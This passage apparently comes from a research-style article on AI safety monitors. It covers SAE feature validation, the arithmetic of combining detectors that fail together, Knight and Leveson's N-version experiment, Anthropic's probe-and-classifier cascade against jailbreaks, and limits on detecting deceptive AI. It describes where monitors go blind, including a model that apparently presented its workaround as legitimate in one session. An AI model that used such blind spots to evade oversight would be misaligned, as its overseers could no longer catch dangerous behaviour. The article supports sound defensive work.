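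The most reliable measure trains classifiers on a few SAE features across the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled. But even with this measure, similar SAEs were hard to tell apart. Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, each trained with three seeds. Only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than random variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other scores, the best variant was different for each seed.

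*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which Chanin also cites, found that baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on label scores, concept detection and causal editing. A good benchmark score therefore doesn't replace testing the features a monitor will use. Chanin points out that a benchmark can give repeatable scores and still measure the wrong thing. A feature can likewise recur in every run and still measure the wrong thing.

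### Four properties to test separately

| Property | Test | Effect on a monitor if the feature fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reproducible | Train several dictionaries with different seeds. Check whether each has a feature with a similar direction that fires on the same tokens. | The alarm can still work on a fixed model, but engineers may lose it when they retrain the dictionary, and outsiders may be unable to find it independently. |
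| Sensitive | Run fresh dangerous cases, grouped by kind, and measure the share that cross the alarm threshold. | The monitor silently misses dangerous cases, possibly every case of one kind. |
| Specific | Run ordinary transcripts and harmless cases that resemble the danger, and measure the share that cross the threshold. | False alarms take up reviewers' time and can hide the real ones. |
| Causally involved | Remove or amplify the feature, and compare the change in the relevant behaviour with changes in other behaviour. | The alarm can still work, but it doesn't explain the model's conduct, and further training may break the link between the feature and the danger. |

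## How much redundancy helps when detectors fail together

Even a well-tested detector will miss some dangerous cases, so a team may want to run several at once. But if all of them miss the same cases, the extra detectors add compute and false alarms without catching anything new.

### Three rules for combining detectors

Suppose four detectors scan every transcript, and each misses 20% of dangerous cases and flags 1% of harmless ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so knowing that one detector missed a case doesn't change the odds that another missed it.

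The simplest rule is to flag a transcript if any detector does. This any-alarm rule misses a dangerous case only if all four detectors miss it, which happens 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of the time. But each detector adds its own false alarms, so the false-positive rate rises to 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9%.

A vote requires several detectors to agree. With four detectors a strict majority is three, though a team could also settle for two.

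| Rule | Dangerous cases missed | Harmless cases flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One detector alone | 20% | 1% |
| Any alarm | 0.16% | 3.9% |
| At least two of four | 2.7% | 0.06% |
| At least three of four | 18% | 0.0004% |

In the earlier example of a service with ten million transcripts, 100 of them dangerous, the any-alarm rule would catch nearly all 100 but flag about 394,000 harmless transcripts. Requiring two alarms would miss about three dangerous transcripts and flag about 5,900 harmless ones. A strict majority would flag only about 40 harmless transcripts, but it would miss almost as many dangerous ones as a single detector does.

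The other option is to average the detectors' scores and apply one threshold to the average. Suppose harmless cases score 0 on average and dangerous ones 3.17, and both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then gives each detector a 1% false-positive rate and a 20% miss rate. Averaging four independent scores halves the standard deviation, so a threshold of 1.16 keeps the false-positive rate at 1% and lowers the miss rate to about 0.003%.

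Averaging does well here because it uses weak evidence that the other rules discard. Four scores of 1.5 trigger no single detector, but their average is above 1.16. However, averaging can miss a danger that only one detector recognises. If that detector scores 4 and the other three score 0, the average is 1.0 and the case passes, although the any-alarm rule would have caught it. Averaging therefore suits noisy versions of the same detector, while the any-alarm rule suits detectors for different dangers, such as the specialised deception probes.

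### A common cause sets a floor

All of these figures assume that the detectors fail independently. In a common-cause failure, several detectors fail at once for the same reason. Engineers know this problem from hardware, where one vibration can disable all three copies of an aircraft part.

Suppose a quarter of each detector's misses have a common cause. Then 5% of dangerous cases get past every detector. On the other 95%, each detector independently misses 15.8%, which keeps its total miss rate at 20%. For n detectors under the any-alarm rule, the joint miss rate is

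0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158ⁿ

| Detectors | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses with a common cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.06% |
| 8 | 0.0003% | 5.00% |

With these shared failures, four detectors miss about 30 times as many cases as the independence assumption predicts, and adding four more barely reduces the misses. A team that tests its detectors one at a time can't tell whether they share failures, because each detector misses 20% of cases either way.

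The common cause also changes which rule is best. Requiring two alarms out of four now misses 6.3%, only slightly more than the any-alarm rule, and still avoids most of the false alarms. That advantage shrinks if false alarms also have common causes. If a quarter of them do, the two-alarm rule flags 0.28% of harmless cases instead of 0.06%.

The any-alarm rule catches more dangerous cases partly because it flags more cases overall. With the bell curves above, a single detector with its threshold lowered to also flag 3.9% of harmless cases would miss about 8% of dangerous ones. Four independent detectors would still miss about one-fiftieth as many. If no threshold catches the shared 5%, the single detector would miss about 10%, and adding three more detectors would only halve its misses.

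Misses can be correlated even when no case is impossible to catch. Let θ be the chance that a newly trained detector misses a particular case. If the training runs are independent, n detectors all miss that case with probability θⁿ. For two detectors, the joint miss rate over all cases is

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Whenever some cases are harder than others, even detectors from independent training runs tend to miss the same cases. For example, if each detector misses 40% of the harder half of the cases and none of the easier half, its overall miss rate is 20%. Four such detectors jointly miss 1.28% of cases, eight times the 0.16% expected if their misses were independent across all cases.

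### The variance of an average

Averaged scores have a similar floor. Suppose n scores each have variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

Var(s̄) = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

Adding detectors shrinks the right-hand term towards zero but leaves ρσ² unchanged. With ρ = 0.5, adding detectors can't remove more than half of the variance. The table shows how this affects the miss rate in the running example, with the false-positive rate held at 1%.

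| Correlation ρ | Misses with four detectors | Misses with unlimited detectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.003% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 0.003% |
| 0.5 | 4.6% | 1.6% |
| 0.8 | 13% | 11% |

An unlimited number of detectors with correlation ρ is worth 1/ρ independent ones, which is why 0.003% appears in the table twice.

Engineers have to measure ρ, the correlation between detectors' scores, separately for dangerous cases and harmless ones. When the two are mixed, good detectors correlate strongly simply because they all score dangerous cases higher. Even when ρ is measured separately, it may not reveal a shared cause of failure that affects only a rare kind of case. For example, two detectors may make nearly unrelated errors on most deceptive cases but both give low scores to every faked test result.

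### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers faced the same question in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, and a voter selects the majority output. Those who predicted very high reliability assumed that the programs would fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption:

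1. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine a specification for part of an anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor.
2. Twenty-seven students each wrote a version, nine in Virginia and 18 in Irvine, with instructions not to discuss the work.
3. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Every version got a different set, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults everywhere.
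4. The researchers ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs where eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 inputs with multiple failures. The difference is 100 standard deviations, which is too large to be chance.

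The students' separation didn't prevent shared failures. One Virginia version failed 323 times, and one Irvine version failed on all of those inputs. If the two had failed independently, we would expect them to share less than one failure.

Some of the shared faults were mistakes that anyone might make. To check whether three points lie on a line, a program can test whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounding. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. These differences in difficulty correspond to the variation in θ above.

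Supporters of N-version programming, mainly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, objected that the experiment's student programmers had worked without proper development standards, that the tests were inadequate and that the task was too small to allow much diversity. They also said their own experiment had produced different results, with only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

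In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a voter compares outputs, so the important question is whether failures coincide. Different faults can cause failures on the same input, and the UCLA group hadn't reported a test of whether failures were independent. They also argued that UCLA's much longer specification dictated algorithms, leaving less room for diversity. A later NASA-led experiment, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used 20 programs from four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, this experiment, in which one of their critics took part, also rejected the hypothesis that failures are independent.

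The evidence favours Knight and Leveson on independence itself. The critics may be right that stricter methods would reduce shared failures, but they offered no controlled comparison. Both experiments used small programs, and Knight and Leveson say their result may not extend to other applications.

Redundancy is still useful despite this result. The reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single version and 0.00004 for a group of three, which is about 18 times lower. If failures were independent, the individual rates would imply an improvement of more than 600 times. A team that assumed independence would have got a much better system than a single program, but would have greatly underestimated its risk.

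N-version programming was expensive, so it was mostly used in safety-critical systems. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with it again because language models can write additional versions cheaply. It is even easier to produce versions of an SAE by changing the random seed, but these versions have much more in common than the students' programs did.

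### What a new seed can change

Dictionaries that differ only in their seeds share the model, the layer, the training data and the objective. Engineers usually also choose the features with the same contrastive pairs. Any of these shared elements can cause the detectors to fail together.

| Reason for the failure | Does reseeding help? | What else might help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training ended in a local optimum without the needed feature | Yes, if other runs often find the feature | A probe for the concept |
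| The feature's direction is slightly off, so borderline cases score too low | Yes, if the error differs between runs | Averaging the scores |
| The feature is an artifact of one run and causes false alarms | Yes, under a vote | Testing on harmless cases |
| The layer's activations don't contain the information | No | Another layer, or a monitor that reads the text |
| The training text has almost no examples of the danger | No | Different training data |
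| The dictionary is too small | Rarely | A larger dictionary |
| The loss rewards absorption | Rarely | Watching the specific features as well, or a probe |
| The contrastive pairs define the danger badly | No | Examples from another team |
| A model update has shifted the activations | No | Retraining and new validation |

The θ formula fits seeds well because their random starts are independent. In the top rows, θ is between 0 and 1, so joint misses fall as the team adds dictionaries. In the rows where a new seed doesn't help, θ is close to 1 for the affected cases, so they remain in the floor. Nobody knows how a real monitor's misses divide between these two groups.

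The risk from a missing feature is also all or nothing. If 80% of runs learn a feature, the chance that four dictionaries all lack it is 0.16%. That is a team's chance of missing every case that depends on the feature, not the share of those cases it will miss. If any of the four dictionaries has the feature, the team has a detector for those cases.

Once several dictionaries have the feature, combining the copies may help little. In Lim and colleagues' tests, the activity of matched features had a correlation of 0.90. If the copies' errors were as strongly correlated, averaging four copies in the running example would cut the miss rate only from 20% to about 17%. The small gains from bagging in concept detection are consistent with this. Boosting varies more than the seed, but tests of boosting didn't measure whether the dictionaries miss different cases.

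### Mixing a probe with text classifiers

A team can get more varied detectors by changing what they read. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested this at Anthropic on jailbreaks that sought help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They used three detectors:

- a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, the model they were protecting, from all of its layers
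- a small text classifier, made by fine-tuning the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge conversations
- an extra-small text classifier, based on a model about a third of that size

The test set had about 7,000 conversations from red-teamers, people who try to defeat a system's safeguards so that its developers can fix them. None of them had contributed to the classifiers' training data. Cunningham and colleagues set each detector and each combination to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations, so a combination couldn't look better merely by flagging more.

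Alone, the probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. This was better than the extra-small classifier and almost as good as the small one. Cunningham and colleagues then combined detectors in pairs by taking a weighted average of their logits, which are the scores before conversion to probabilities:

z = α · z₁ + (1 − α) · z₂

The probe and the small classifier together did substantially better than either alone, and better than any other combination tested. Pairing the two text classifiers gave only a modest gain. The probe and the small classifier also ranked the same conversations less similarly than the two text classifiers did, as measured by Spearman correlation. The paper plots these comparisons as bars without printing their values.

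Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the probe's signals complement those of the text classifiers. This fits the variance formula, but the argument has two gaps. First, the probe is better than the extra-small classifier, so the mixed pair would probably have gained more even if the correlations had been equal. Second, two detectors can have weakly correlated scores because they rank most conversations differently, yet still miss the same few attacks. The researchers also chose each pair's α using the test data, though this probably matters little for the mixed pair, since equal weights worked almost as well.

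The probe and the classifiers also had nearly the same training data, and the probe's labels came from a classifier built from Claude Sonnet 4. If that data lacks a type of attack, both could still miss it.

### What the cascade costs

Running a language model over every conversation takes a lot of compute. The probe reuses activations that the protected model has already computed, so it adds almost no compute. Cunningham and colleagues therefore combined the two detectors in a cascade, where the probe screens all traffic and sends only suspicious conversations to the classifier. On the red-team data, a cascade let through fewer attacks than the small classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the compute.

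The production version protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a month-long trial, the probe escalated about 5.5% of real traffic. The final score for escalated conversations was 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The table compares this system with three earlier designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

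| System | Compute, relative to the oldest | Real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier reading both together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade with the probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

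The reduction in compute is large and clear. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the new system's additional compute at about 1%. The improvement in robustness over the older cascade is much less certain. Testing found one vulnerability in the new system in 198,000 attempts. At the older cascade's rate, that many attempts would have found 1.7 on average, so the result doesn't show a real difference.

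A cascade misses any harmful conversation that its first stage doesn't escalate. Unlike the any-alarm rule, it requires both stages to flag a conversation. The designers compensate by giving the first stage a low threshold. In the running example, a detector that misses 20% of harmful conversations at a 1% false-positive rate would miss about 6% if it could escalate 5.5% of harmless traffic. Even a perfect second stage couldn't catch those 6%, because it would never see them.

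### Interpretability as one layer among several

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda (2025) makes a related case for mixing methods. He now thinks a common argument for interpretability (the study of how models work internally), which he used to believe, holds studying a model's internals and studying its outputs to different standards. The argument is that reliable oversight has to look inside the model, because a deceptive AI can say whatever its overseers want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes.

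Both a model's behaviour and the tools for reading its internals can mislead researchers. Nanda points to superposition, in which models pack many concepts into fewer neurons, and to errors in the best available techniques. These problems arise even when a model doesn't try to hide its thoughts. Proving that a model isn't deceptive is harder still, because researchers can't easily rule out that they missed something.

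He concludes that neither approach is likely to produce highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence without a major breakthrough. He suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for "highly reliable". He is less pessimistic about the powerful systems that come before superintelligence, and he recommends a portfolio of imperfect defences. Interpretability contributes a "de-correlated signal" alongside methods such as having another model read the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers), asking many copies of a model the same question, and setting traps. He would probably start with the chain of thought. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he also called himself a convert to probes.

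The running example shows why it matters that detectors are "de-correlated". Five independent detectors that each miss 20% of dangerous cases would together catch 99.97% of them, which would meet Nanda's standard. If the detectors share the common cause of failure, no number of them would catch more than 95%.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, raise correlated failure as a problem for the whole strategy of layered safety. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if they were independent, but once in ten if they were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though to varying degrees. Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out monitoring,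 so it doesn't show how strongly the failures of a probe and a text monitor are correlated.

Those two could still fail for the same reason, however. If a model represents its workaround as legitimate, as Claude Mythos Preview apparently did in one session, neither its written reasoning nor a probe for knowing deception would reveal the problem. The layers can also depend on the same later step. In Anthropic's April monitor, a Claude-based pipeline discarded flagged transcripts that it judged harmless, and a mistake there would lose the alarm regardless of which feature had raised it.

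There are also reasons to think the text monitor could fail where an activation monitor still works. One reader of Nanda's post argued that companies push hard for models to produce friendly-looking outputs, so a model's internals may be more faithful than its words. Another doubted that people will be able to read the reasoning of the models they most need to control.

Dung and Mai conclude that a safeguard with unusual weaknesses can be worth more than a better one with the usual weaknesses. Suppose the four detectors with a common cause of failure all miss the same 5.06% of cases. Adding more detectors of the same kind can't bring this below 5%. A fifth detector that misses half of all cases, but independently of the others, would bring it down to about 2.5%.

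### Why joint misses are hard to measure

A team has to count the dangerous cases that its detectors miss together to know whether it has such a detector. Knight and Leveson could count joint failures because they had a trusted program to supply the right answers and could generate a million inputs. For deception, there is no such program, and confirmed cases are scarce. The AgentDecept tests of deception probes had fewer than 40 positive trajectories.

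With 40 confirmed cases, two detectors that each miss 20% would both miss the same 1.6 cases on average if they were independent, and 2.9 if a quarter of their misses had a common cause. A team couldn't tell these apart from a single test. It would need roughly 260 cases for a good chance of detecting the difference, even if it already knew each detector's miss rate exactly. To show with 95% confidence that less than 0.16% of cases get past all four detectors in a set, it would need about 1,900 cases, with at least one detector catching each. Butler and Finelli go further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that at the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical software, experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at all.

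This problem is worse if a team learns of deception mainly through its alarms, because a case that every detector misses never enters the records. Suppose there are 100 dangerous transcripts and all four detectors miss the same five. The team can confirm at most 95. Each detector will appear to miss about 16%, and the joint miss rate will appear to be zero.

The capture-recapture method, which estimated how many features were missing from two dictionaries, fails here in the same way. Two of the detectors would each catch 80 of the 100 cases, with an average of about 67.4 caught by both, so the method would estimate the total as 80 × 80 / 67.4, or about 95. It leaves out the five cases with a common cause because it assumes that the detectors miss cases independently.

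Reading transcripts at random avoids this bias, but only one transcript in two million contains a missed case (five in ten million). At five minutes per transcript, a reviewer would need more than 160,000 hours to find one on average, and might not recognise it.

Teams can instead make their own test cases by instructing models to lie or training them to pursue hidden goals, which can supply thousands of examples with known answers. But the measured correlation between detector failures depends on the mix of easy and hard cases, and the people who write the tests may overlook the same kinds of deception as the people who built the detectors. Knight and Leveson describe a similar problem in software in their reply, where a later study of eight programs found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. Teams can partly guard against this by having outsiders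 write some test cases, and by withholding whole kinds of deception from the detectors' training to see whether they then fail together.
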